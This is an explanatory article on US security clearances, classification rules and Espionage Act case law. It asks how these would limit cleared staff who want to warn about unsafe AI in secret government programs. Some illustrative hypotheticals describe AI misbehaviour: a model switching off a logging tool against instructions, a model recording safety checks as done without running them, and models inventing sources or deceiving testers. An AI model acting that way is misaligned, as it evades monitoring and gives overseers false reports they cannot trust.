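# Whistleblowing and internal dissent about AI risk under security clearances

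## What does a security clearance require of the person who holds it?

A security clearance is a government's decision that it may trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. Information is classified when the government formally marks it as secret because its release could harm national security. In the United States, clearance holders include soldiers, intelligence analysts, civil servants and more than a million people in private industry, who work at some 12,000 facilities. The industry figures come from *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, a notice from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA).

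Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger by someone inside an organisation. For most employees, the legal question is whether the employer may punish them for it. A person with a security clearance must first establish whether they are allowed to tell the listener at all. This problem now extends to artificial intelligence because governments are bringing advanced AI into classified work, and some people have proposed a single secret state project to build it. An engineer in such a program who thought a system was unsafe would have to work within rules that officials wrote mostly with weapons, codes and spies in mind.

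Presidents have made most of those rules by executive order. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which Congress placed under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* points out. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs nearly everything else.

That order was still in force in August 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) is the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system. Its director, Michael Thomas, describes the order as the source of the current rules in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). In a formal notice in August 2026, ISOO (2026) cited several of the order's sections by their original numbers, so it is unlikely that they had recently been rewritten. The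 Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) lists modernising the system among its priorities but mentions no successor order. A President could issue one without asking Congress, as Obama did when he revoked the 1995 order and replaced it with this one.

### Levels, compartments and need-to-know

Officials classify information at one of three levels, according to the harm they expect from unauthorised disclosure. Under the Obama administration's order, information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "damage" to national security, Secret if it could be expected to cause "serious damage", and Top Secret if "exceptionally grave damage". The classifying official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and should choose the lower level when in significant doubt. The government must own the information,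 control it, or have had it produced. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, two of which would cover much of what AI staff write down: scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems.

To see a given classified document, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know". The order defines a need to know as a determination within the executive branch that a particular recipient requires particular information to perform, or help with, a lawful government function. In practice, an engineer may judge whether a colleague qualifies, but that judgment must be based on the colleague's official task, not on a shared worry about safety.

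Some classified information carries restrictions beyond those of its classification level. The Department of Justice's *28 CFR 17.18* defines Sensitive Compartmented Information as classified material that has special handling rules because it derives from particularly sensitive intelligence sources and methods. Agencies divide it into compartments, and access to one does not give access to another. A special access program similarly restricts access to a specific class of information, often about a weapon or a technology.

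The Obama administration's order allows only six officials and their principal deputies to create a special access program, unless the President authorises someone else. The six are the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence and the secretaries of Defense, State, Energy and Homeland Security. They may create a program only if a statute requires it or they make a specific finding that the threat to the information is exceptional and ordinary access rules will not protect it. The number of people with access should be "reasonably small". For extraordinarily sensitive programs, an agency head can also restrict access within the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) to only its director.

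These arrangements limit what a spy or a careless employee can give away, but they also stop colleagues from comparing what they have seen. Suppose two engineers with Top Secret clearances test the same AI model for two different special access programs, and in each program the model once switches off a logging tool against its instructions. Each engineer sees a single odd event and may reasonably attribute it to a bug. Neither is allowed to ask the other about it, and if the existence of the programs is itself secret, neither knows there is anyone to ask. Only a person with access to both programs could notice that the event had happened twice.

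Staff cannot always avoid restrictions on disclosure by sharing only unclassified information. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association that none reveals alone, and that association meets the ordinary standards for classification. A list of minor incidents could qualify.

Some provisions of the order favour disclosure. Agency heads must make classified information as accessible as possible to people who qualify for it. In an emergency that involves an imminent threat to life, an agency head or a designee may also authorise disclosure to people who do not qualify. An engineer who sees the danger can only ask them to do so.

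### What the holder signs, and for how long

Everyone who receives access to classified information signs Standard Form 312, the Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement. *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*, a Federation of American Scientists article on the form's 2013 revision, called the form a binding legal agreement and reported that nearly 5 million people held clearances at the time. The signer promises never to divulge classified information without verifying that the government has authorised the recipient to receive it or obtaining written permission. A signer who is unsure whether something is classified must ask an authorised official before disclosing it. The signer also acknowledges that a breach may end the clearance and the job, may be a crime, and may oblige them to hand over any money they earn from the disclosure.

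The 2013 revision of the agreement added paragraph 10, which preserves any rights that other laws give employees to communicate with Congress, or to report illegality and dangers to public health or safety to an inspector general. An inspector general is an official inside an agency who investigates waste, abuse and illegality. The promise of silence therefore has exceptions, but their scope depends on those other laws.

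People with access to compartmented intelligence sign a second agreement, Form 4414. It mainly adds prepublication review, the duty to submit writing for government approval before publishing it.

Both agreements bind the signer during access and "at all times thereafter", unless the government releases them in writing. Without a release, an engineer who leaves a secret AI program at thirty is still bound at seventy. The information, however, is supposed to be declassified eventually. Under the Obama administration's order, the classifying official sets a date or event for declassification. The default is ten years and the usual maximum is twenty-five, with exceptions such as the identity of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Agencies can also obtain exemptions to keep material secret longer.

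A leak does not automatically declassify information, so a cleared person may not discuss a secret just because a newspaper has printed it. Staff who leave may not take classified material with them, so a former engineer who wants to warn someone about an AI system may remember the test results but will have no copies of them.

### Contacts, travel and colleagues

Clearance holders must also report parts of their private lives. The Security Executive Agent (2017), who is the Director of National Intelligence, set the common reporting duties in Directive 3. Cleared people must submit an itinerary for private foreign travel and, with some exceptions, wait for approval before they go. They must report any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service, and any continuing association with a foreign national that involves affection, personal obligation or intimacy. They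 must also report contact in which they exchange personal information with a foreign national, but generally not casual public contact. People cleared at the Top Secret level must also report foreign bank accounts, marriages, live-in partners and unusual windfalls of $10,000 or more. Anyone who fails to report can lose their clearance.

These duties have bound contractors as well as officials since February 2021, under the rule that DCSA administers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies them to its contractors and to cleared staff of the companies it licenses, according to NRC's *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders*. They would burden AI researchers more than most people, because much of the field's ordinary work happens at conferences abroad and among colleagues who are foreign citizens.

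Two of the duties directly affect anyone thinking of speaking out. Under the Security Executive Agent's directive, a cleared person must report any approach from a journalist seeking classified information, even if the journalist gets none. Cleared people must also report one another for reasons that include criminal conduct, drug misuse, "an unwillingness to comply with rules and regulations" and any activity that raises doubts about a colleague's continued eligibility. The directive does not make disagreement reportable, and an engineer who argues that a model is unsafe has broken no security rule. But the wording is loose enough that a hostile manager could use it to report a stubborn dissenter, and a cautious employee may well think of that before arguing.

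### Dissent, authorised reports and leaks

People use the word "whistleblower" for three acts that the law treats very differently. One example can illustrate all three: a cleared engineer is testing an AI model meant to plan supply flights for the air force, and finds that the model sometimes records safety checks as complete without running them.

Internal dissent is disagreement voiced inside the organisation, to people entitled to hear it. For example, an engineer might write a classified memo to the program manager arguing that deployment should wait. This breaks no secrecy rule, because the manager is entitled to read the memo. The weakness of this approach is that a delay may threaten the manager's own schedule.

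In an authorised report, a cleared person reports classified matters to a recipient the law permits, such as an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. Here the engineer sends the test records over a secure network to the agency's inspector general. The report is lawful even though the manager would have forbidden it. The law still may not protect the engineer from retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, loss of clearance or some other punishment for reporting, because that protection depends on further conditions.

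A leak is the disclosure of classified information to someone not authorised to receive it. The engineer would be leaking by giving the same records to a reporter, or by describing them to a university expert on AI safety who has no clearance. Under the Obama administration's order, whether a disclosure is unauthorised depends on who receives the information, not on the engineer's motive or the truth of the warning. Even a friend with a Top Secret clearance would be an unauthorised recipient without a need to know. The Security Executive Agent uses a wider definition that includes confirming or acknowledging classified information, so an engineer who only tells a reporter "yes, that's right" has made an unauthorised disclosure.

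### The ban on secrecy as a cover-up

The engineer may object to the secrecy itself. Section 1.7 of the Obama administration's order forbids officials to classify information, or keep it classified, in order to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error" or to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency". An agency that marked an AI test report Secret because the results were embarrassing would break this rule.

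The rule is hard to enforce because it concerns purpose. A report that an AI system fails under certain conditions is embarrassing, but it also describes a vulnerability that an adversary could exploit, which is a legitimate reason to keep it secret. An official who classifies the report for that reason has complied with the order, even if doing so also prevents embarrassment. Proving a breach would require evidence that the official's aim was concealment, and the official is unlikely to have put that in writing.

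The executive branch handles almost all enforcement. A cleared person who believes in good faith that a classification is improper may challenge it. Section 1.8 requires agencies to encourage and expect such challenges, protect challengers from retribution and offer review by an impartial official or panel. If the agency refuses the challenge, the challenger can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members are senior representatives of the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence's office and the National Security Advisor. The information stays classified while the challenge and any appeal are pending.

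The panel's declassification decisions bind every agency, and only the President can reverse them. According to ISOO's notice, the panel's staff then post the declassified information publicly. A successful challenge is thus a lawful way to make a hidden test result public, but it is likely to be very slow. ISOO reported that more than 1,200 appeals, including requests from the public, were waiting in August 2026, more than half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. A challenge would therefore be of little use to an engineer worried about a system that goes into service next month.

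ISOO takes complaints from people inside and outside government. It can report violations to the agency concerned and require that agency to declassify information. Its reach is modest, however. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) lists five on-site inspections for that year. The office also examined nine classification guides, the documents that tell staff what to mark secret, and found eight deficient in some respect. The failings were mostly of form, such as a missing signature or no stated reason for classification. They are not evidence of cover-ups, but they suggest that much careless classification goes uncorrected until someone checks.

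Agency heads can discipline officials who misuse classification, with penalties from a reprimand to removal, but the agency head may be among those the secret protects. The engineer cannot sue under the order, because section 6.2 expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A person who requests a record under the Freedom of Information Act can ask a judge to review whether an agency classified it properly, but that right comes from the Act, and judges usually defer to the agency.

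### Why warnings from AI staff matter

Outsiders can often inspect a finished bridge or aircraft and judge it for themselves. Much of the evidence about an AI model, however, emerges while its developers are training and testing it, and is kept in internal test results and incident logs. The people running the system see that evidence first. Others see it only if the developer shares it or the model later misbehaves where they can observe it.

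Even the United States government depends on such sharing. President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that covers early access to AI models. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* says the order lets developers voluntarily give the government certain new models up to 30 days before other partners get them. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had set 90 days. Thirty days with a nearly finished model is useful, but the developer's staff will have worked with it for much longer and will know which tests it failed during development.

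Once a commercial model reaches the public, customers, academics and rival companies can find the faults that its makers missed or kept quiet about. They may never see a model that a government builds and uses in secret. If such a model behaves dangerously in a test, the only people who know may be the few dozen with access to that program, each of whom has signed the agreements described above.

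## How much AI work is already secret, and how could more become so?

Commercial labs still build the leading American AI models, and most of their staff don't need security clearances. Secrecy mainly begins after a model is built, when agencies run it on classified networks or test what it can do. In late 2026, however, the government was also considering clearances for one kind of research inside the labs.

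### Commercial models on classified networks

In May 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 networks handle Secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). The military had already used OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools in some scenarios. The new terms extend them to everyday operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026).

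Staff may take up the classified tools as quickly as they took up GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform. More than 1.3 million people used it in five months and set up hundreds of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

These agreements cover running models, not building them, so the researchers who trained a model can still discuss how it behaves in ordinary use. But on a secret network, the questions officers ask the model, its answers and its failures may all be classified. Suppose a company's cleared engineer discovers there that the model invents sources when it summarises intelligence reports. The engineer would not be allowed to tell the uncleared colleagues who trained the model about it, although they are the most likely to find the cause.

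Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is not on the list. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the agreements followed a major contract dispute between the company and the department over ethical limits on using AI in warfare and surveillance. Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

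*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes how two federal courts disagreed about this. In August a court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November.

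Anthropic was objecting as a supplier. It could refuse the terms, explain its reasons in public and sue, all without revealing a secret, because the argument was about which uses a contract should allow. It suffered serious consequences, but it had options that a cleared employee lacks. An engineer who objected to a secret use of a model could resign, but could not tell the public what the use was.

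### The national laboratories and government testing

The Department of Energy's national laboratories do both open and secret research. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that requires the department to build a platform linking the laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data. Researchers are to use it to train scientific models and AI agents. Much of the intended work is open science, in fields such as fusion and new materials, but some of the laboratories also design nuclear weapons, and the order requires the platform to follow classification rules.

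Those rules are unusually strict when they apply to weapons science. Restricted Data is information on nuclear weapons and materials that US law treats as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. If an AI agent at a laboratory worked out a new feature of a warhead, its output would presumably be secret before any official had read it.

The government also tests commercial models under the June 2026 executive order on early access. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the United States, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies share their assessments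 with developers "as appropriate". A lab could therefore learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning how the government measured it, or only its cleared staff might see the details.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for developing or releasing them, but practice may differ. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei likens this to "a secret regulatory regime". The article names neither the models nor the people who described the practice, so outsiders cannot easily check it. If the article is right, lab staff already work under government decisions they may be unable to discuss.

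### The NSA's proposals on cryptography

On December 6, 2026 Reuters reported that the NSA was weighing much tighter control of one field, the use of AI to find weaknesses in encryption. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* carries the Reuters text, which relies on two anonymous people familiar with the matter. They described three possible rules:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
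- Commercial AI users would face limits on using models to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings in AI-backed code-breaking.

The same sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work had effectively stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic paused in October. VandeHei, writing the same day, was less sure that every lab had complied.

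This followed unexpectedly fast progress. According to VandeHei, the labs told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI, that they had not broken modern encryption but could plausibly do so with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The discussions had begun in the summer, and the labs and the government kept them private for months. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) traces how the story came out over about a week, in The Information, the New York Times, Axios and then Reuters. On December 5 OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

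The NSA has shared its proposed rules with AI companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them. Wheatley (2026) writes in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that the NSA intends to require clearances, which goes further than the Reuters text supports. The government often requires clearances for private staff who do sensitive work for it, but it has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

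Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how this research is done and "who sees what when". Others doubt the plan would work. Experts quoted by Wheatley pointed out that the labs employ researchers from many countries, so a clearance rule could shut foreign staff out of work they had written themselves. Foreign competitors would also continue their work. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," said Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert. He also questioned whether an agency that both protects and breaks codes can be trusted with such discoveries, a reasonable worry for a researcher who mainly wants a weakness fixed.

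The pause required no clearances. The NSA asked the companies for it, and the companies instructed their staff. A researcher who thought banks and hospitals should have heard in the summer about the weaknesses had made no promise to the government, but their employer still had reasons to keep the matter quiet.

### Legal routes to secrecy

The government would need a legal basis to make a request like this binding. It has several options, some of which apply even to people who never signed an agreement.

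The simplest way to make more AI work secret is by contract. A company agrees that certain work is classified and that only cleared staff will do it, usually in return for money or access, and those staff sign the standard nondisclosure agreement. These obligations don't bind anyone else, so an uncleared colleague, a university mathematician or a rival company could make the same discovery and publish it, subject to their own employer's rules. An employee who refuses a clearance does not take on its duties, but may have to move to other work. Because only a few labs are at the frontier, the NSA could achieve much of what it wants through agreements with them, without any new law.

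The government has limited power to classify private research done without a government contract. A theorem that a lab proves with its own money normally falls outside the classification order, because the government did not commission it and does not own or control it. An NSA assessment of the theorem could still be secret. The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. It does not impose a general duty of silence on people who never signed an agreement, although some criminal laws on national security information do apply to them.

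Invention secrecy orders bind people who never signed a secrecy agreement. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies can inspect patent applications that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that publishing an invention would be harmful, the Commissioner for Patents must order the inventor to keep it secret, even if the government had no part in the work. An order lasts for up to a year, and the government can renew it. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received an order for a cipher device, but the government withdrew the order after public protest. The process starts with a patent application, so it doesn't cover an AI lab that keeps its training methods as trade secrets or a researcher who posts a result online without applying for a patent.

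Export controls also apply to everyone, but they require a licence only to send listed technology abroad or, under the deemed export rule, to release it to a foreign national inside the United States. They could split a lab's research team by citizenship, but they would not stop an American employee from describing a dangerous model to a member of Congress. The Commerce Department's rules generally exempt published information and research intended for publication.

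The government last tried to restrain cryptography on this scale in the 1990s, when it required export licences for many encryption programs. Daniel Bernstein, who had written one called Snuffle, argued that this stopped him from teaching or publishing his own work. A federal district court agreed, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025). On appeal, the judges distinguished code that people read from code that only a machine reads. The case never reached the Supreme Court and set no binding precedent, so courts have not settled how far the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects software. Mark and Scher expect the amendment to cover the algorithms that researchers write and discuss, but probably not a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

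### Could Congress make AI research secret from birth?

The most far-reaching route would be a new statute modelled on Restricted Data, in which Congress would define a category of AI research as secret from the moment anyone produced it. The statute would bind a graduate student with no government ties as firmly as an NSA employee.

Mark and Scher argue that only Congress could do this. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise an agency before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance, and no existing law gives any agency such power over AI research. The same objection would probably apply to the NSA's proposals if the agency tried to impose them on unwilling companies by itself.

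A statute would then have to satisfy the First Amendment. An order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as requiring the government to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, not just a general national security reason.

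*United States v. The Progressive* (1979) is the only case in which a court has directly applied the idea of secrecy from birth to a publisher. The magazine, based in Wisconsin, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had pieced the explanation together from public sources, interviews and visits to nuclear plants. The government argued that the article still contained Restricted Data and asked a federal judge to block it.

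The judge blocked publication. The judge accepted that the article might help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster, though it was not a do-it-yourself guide and building a bomb would also take a large industrial effort. The judge reasoned that wrongly banning the article would damage free speech, but wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. The Atomic Energy Act also mattered because it expressly allowed the government to seek such an order, whereas no comparable statute had supported the government in the Pentagon Papers case.

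The ban lasted about six months. While the appeal was pending, a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter with much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* printed the article. No higher court ruled on whether the ban was lawful. The decision shows that one judge would enforce secrecy from birth against people who had never signed a secrecy agreement, but it does not bind other courts.

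In an AI case, a statute that clearly defined the secret and authorised court orders would again put the government in a better position than it had in 1971. Proving the danger would be the harder task. Everyone in the 1979 courtroom knew that hydrogen bombs worked. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones, and conclude that the government would need hard evidence.

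That evidence will be stronger for some research than for others. A working method for breaking the encryption that banks use could cause damage within hours of publication, so it resembles the bomb article fairly closely. The evidence would be much weaker for a report that a model deceives its testers, since publication would mainly help people protect themselves. In practice the two may be hard to separate, because a convincing warning often includes the technical details that show the danger is real. The end of the *Progressive* case also supports Soghoian's point about mathematics, since an order against one publisher achieves little if other people can work out the same thing.

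### Proposals for a single state project

A centralised project would bring far more research under secrecy at once, mostly by contract. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the security effects of relations with China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI) (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). Hastings-Woodhouse defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all cognitive areas. The commission only advises Congress, so its recommendation had no legal force.

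*Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed earlier that year, forecasts rather than recommends some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner's reason was that no start-up could keep such a technology secure from foreign spies. The essays describe something closer to a joint venture between the labs, cloud companies and the government than to outright nationalisation, with the core researchers moving into secure government facilities. Those researchers would need clearances, and would have to accept lifelong secrecy or leave the most important work in their field.

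Experts disagree about whether a President could force companies into such a project. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether centralisation is likely or wise, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the President require companies to accept contracts for national defence and direct the supply of essential materials. Read literally, the Act might allow the government to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a leading model. Mark and Scher read it more narrowly, as a tool for securing supplies, not for restricting research. Their reading seems safer for a peacetime programme, since the courts have become less willing to find large powers in old statutes.

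The government has not taken over the labs so far. The order on the Genesis Mission compares the mission's ambition to that of the Manhattan Project, but it covers scientific research, and commercial development continues outside it. When President Trump met AI executives at the White House in September 2026, Basu (2026) summarized the terms for the industry as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

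Intelligence officials have nevertheless become more central to AI policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump chose Clayton to lead a new federal task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group began work in October with a 120-day deadline and told labs to report incidents. As director of national intelligence, Clayton also sets the reporting duties of everyone who holds a clearance. He would be well placed to organise the process if the government decided to clear large numbers of AI researchers, though none of this amounts to a secret state project.

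### Tighter controls inside the labs

Labs can also become more secretive without any change in the law. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the Justice Department's account, which alleges that OpenAI staff found an encrypted recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, and later found a similar device in a bag the engineer had left in another room. The engineer is presumed innocent. OpenAI has dismissed the engineer, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026).

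*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) cites researchers who responded to the case by urging AI companies to control employees' access to sensitive information more tightly. Such controls limit what even a trusted employee can see, whereas vetting examines a person's background before the company trusts them. Both can be sensible defences against spies, but a lab that restricted each team to its own test results would recreate the need-to-know rule and its blind spots, even if no employee held a security clearance.

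## What can a cleared person be punished for disclosing?

The United States has no single law against revealing classified information. Prosecutors choose from several statutes that Congress passed at different times for different kinds of secret. Each statute sets its own requirements for the information, the recipient, and what the defendant knew or intended.

Most leak cases rest on the Espionage Act of 1917. The relevant parts are subsections (d) and (e) of section 793 of the U.S. Code, *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*. They protect information "relating to the national defense" and do not mention classification. Later statutes are narrower. Section 798 covers codes and intercepted communications, and section 1924, *Unauthorized removal and retention of classified documents or material* (2023), covers documents that staff take away. Two sections of the Atomic Energy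 Act, *Communication of Restricted Data* and *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, cover nuclear weapons information.

| Provision | Information | Recipient | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 793(d), for people with lawful access | Relates to the national defence | Anyone "not entitled to receive it" | Wilful; if the information is not in a document or object, also reason to believe it could injure the US or help a foreign nation | 10 years |
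| 18 U.S.C. 793(e), for people without lawful access | As above | As above, though wilfully keeping the material is also a crime | As above | 10 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 798 | Classified, and about codes, cipher equipment or communications intelligence | Any unauthorised person, or the public | Knowing and wilful | 10 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 1924 | Classified documents or materials | None needed | Knowing removal, with intent to keep them somewhere unauthorised | 5 years |
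| 42 U.S.C. 2274 | Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the US or help a foreign nation, or reason to believe the data will be used that way | Life with intent; 10 years with reason to believe |
| 42 U.S.C. 2277, for present and former government staff, contractors and licensees | Restricted Data | Anyone not authorised | Knowing disclosure, with at least reason to believe that the data is restricted and the recipient unauthorised | $12,500 fine, no prison |

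The prison terms are for a single count, and prosecutors often bring several.

The engineer in the earlier example finds that a model for planning air force supply flights records safety checks it has not run. If the engineer gave the classified test records to a reporter, section 793(d) would apply, because the engineer had lawful access to them. If the reporter passed them to an outside AI expert, the wording of section 793(e) would cover the reporter too. An engineer who took the records home to keep and showed them to nobody could still face up to five years in prison under section 1924, compared with a maximum of one year before 2018.

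Section 1924 makes an exception for giving documents to Congress, and section 798 makes one for information that a congressional committee lawfully demands. Section 793 has neither exception, so whether a disclosure to Congress is legal under it depends on whether the particular person receiving the information is entitled to it.

A weapons laboratory employee who knowingly told a newspaper about a warhead design, with no wish to harm anyone, would risk only a fine under section 2277, which seems oddly lenient for disclosing Restricted Data. But prosecutors could presumably charge the same disclosure under section 793, because a warhead design also relates to the national defence.

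### Why a good motive is no defence

In 1984 Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, took three satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier from a colleague's desk. He cut off the borders that marked them as secret and mailed them to *Jane's Defence Weekly*, a British magazine he hoped to work for. A jury convicted him under the Espionage Act. On appeal, he argued that Congress had meant the Act for spies who serve foreign governments, not for people who leak to the press.

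Judge Russell (1988), in *United States of America v. Samuel Loring Morison*, rejected that argument. Section 793 applies to "whoever" gives the material to a person not entitled to it. Section 794 covers delivery to a foreign government and is punishable by up to life in prison or death. Russell also held that the First Amendment does not protect an intelligence employee who takes secret files and gives them to a journalist. The other two judges on the panel took the free speech concerns more seriously but also upheld the conviction.

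The court approved the trial judge's jury instructions, which required the government to prove that it had held the information closely and that the public could not get it. The government also had to prove that disclosure was "potentially damaging" to the United States or might be useful to an enemy. The jury does not weigh that potential damage against any public benefit. If a leaked report would help an adversary confuse an AI system and would also lead Congress to fix the system, the help to the adversary is enough to meet the second requirement.

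The government also had to prove that Morison acted wilfully, which the trial judge defined as acting with "the specific intent to do something that the law forbids". An engineer who knows that a reporter has no clearance, and that the rules prohibit the disclosure, meets this definition even if they are sincerely worried about safety. An engineer who honestly but mistakenly believed that the agency had declassified the report might not have the necessary intent.

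The "reason to believe" wording on unwritten information seemed to offer defendants more protection. Prosecutors charged John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, with telling journalists about colleagues involved in the agency's interrogation program. Kiriakou asked for government documents that might show he had a good-faith motive. In a 2012 *Memorandum Opinion*, Judge Brinkema explained that he could not have them because "reason to believe" concerns what a defendant could foresee, which made his motive irrelevant. Kiriakou later pleaded guilty to revealing a covert officer's identity and was sentenced to 30 months in prison.

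Brinkema disagreed with a 2006 ruling by Judge T. S. Ellis in the prosecution of two pro-Israel lobbyists, Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman. Ellis held that, for unwritten information, the government must show a bad-faith purpose to harm the United States or help a foreign government. Brinkema noted that Kiriakou, unlike the lobbyists, had training in the classification rules, and that an appeals court had since expressed doubts about Ellis's reading. Ellis's test might therefore help an AI expert without a clearance who repeats what a cleared engineer said about a dangerous model, but it is unlikely to help the engineer.

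Judge Wilkinson, who sat with Russell in the Morison case, gave the fullest justification for ignoring motive. He thought the important question was who should decide what becomes public. His answer was Congress and officials accountable to the President, and he would not leave the decision to "even the conscience of the well-meaning employee". If conscience were a defence, he reasoned, any one of the many employees with access could wreck a program that elected officials had chosen, and judges would lack the technical knowledge to say afterwards whether the employee was right.

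This is a serious argument for AI, because an engineer in one compartment may not know that the flaw described in a report also exists in a system soldiers are using. But it works best when the accountable officials know about the problem. If a program manager has kept bad test results from those officials, prosecuting the leak protects a decision that no elected person made. Wilkinson partly accepted this, conceding that voters cannot hold officials to account for material they do not know exists.

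Wilkinson also predicted that the government would rarely prosecute someone who had exposed its ineptitude, because doing so would cause a "political firestorm". Judge Phillips, the third member of the panel, doubted that the word "potentially" excluded much, called jury instructions "a slender reed" to rely on, and thought Congress should write a better law. Congress has not added a public-interest defence to the Espionage Act, though some other countries have one.

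### What the jury hears

Since motive is legally irrelevant, a judge can keep evidence of it from the jury. The trial judge struck out testimony about Morison's patriotism. The judge also excluded evidence of how many people held Secret clearances and of any countermeasures the Soviets had taken. Two reporters were willing to testify that an official had leaked some of the same information to them, but the judge would have made them name the official under cross-examination. Morison's lawyers could still dispute the harm, and a defence witness testified that the Soviets learned nothing new from the material.

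The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 also limits the classified information a defendant can use at trial. Before trial, the defendant must tell the government which classified information they expect to reveal. The judge then decides, usually in a closed hearing, whether it is relevant and admissible. If it is, the government can offer a summary or an admission of certain facts in its place. The judge must accept the substitute if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defence. If no substitute meets that standard and the government still refuses to release the information, the judge can dismiss the charges.

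Prosecutors sometimes want to show evidence to the jury but not to the public. In the lobbyists' case, *U.S. v. Rosen*, the government asked to do this with a substantial amount of classified material. Ellis (2007) rejected the plan, which would have closed much of the trial to the public, and the government dropped the case in 2009.

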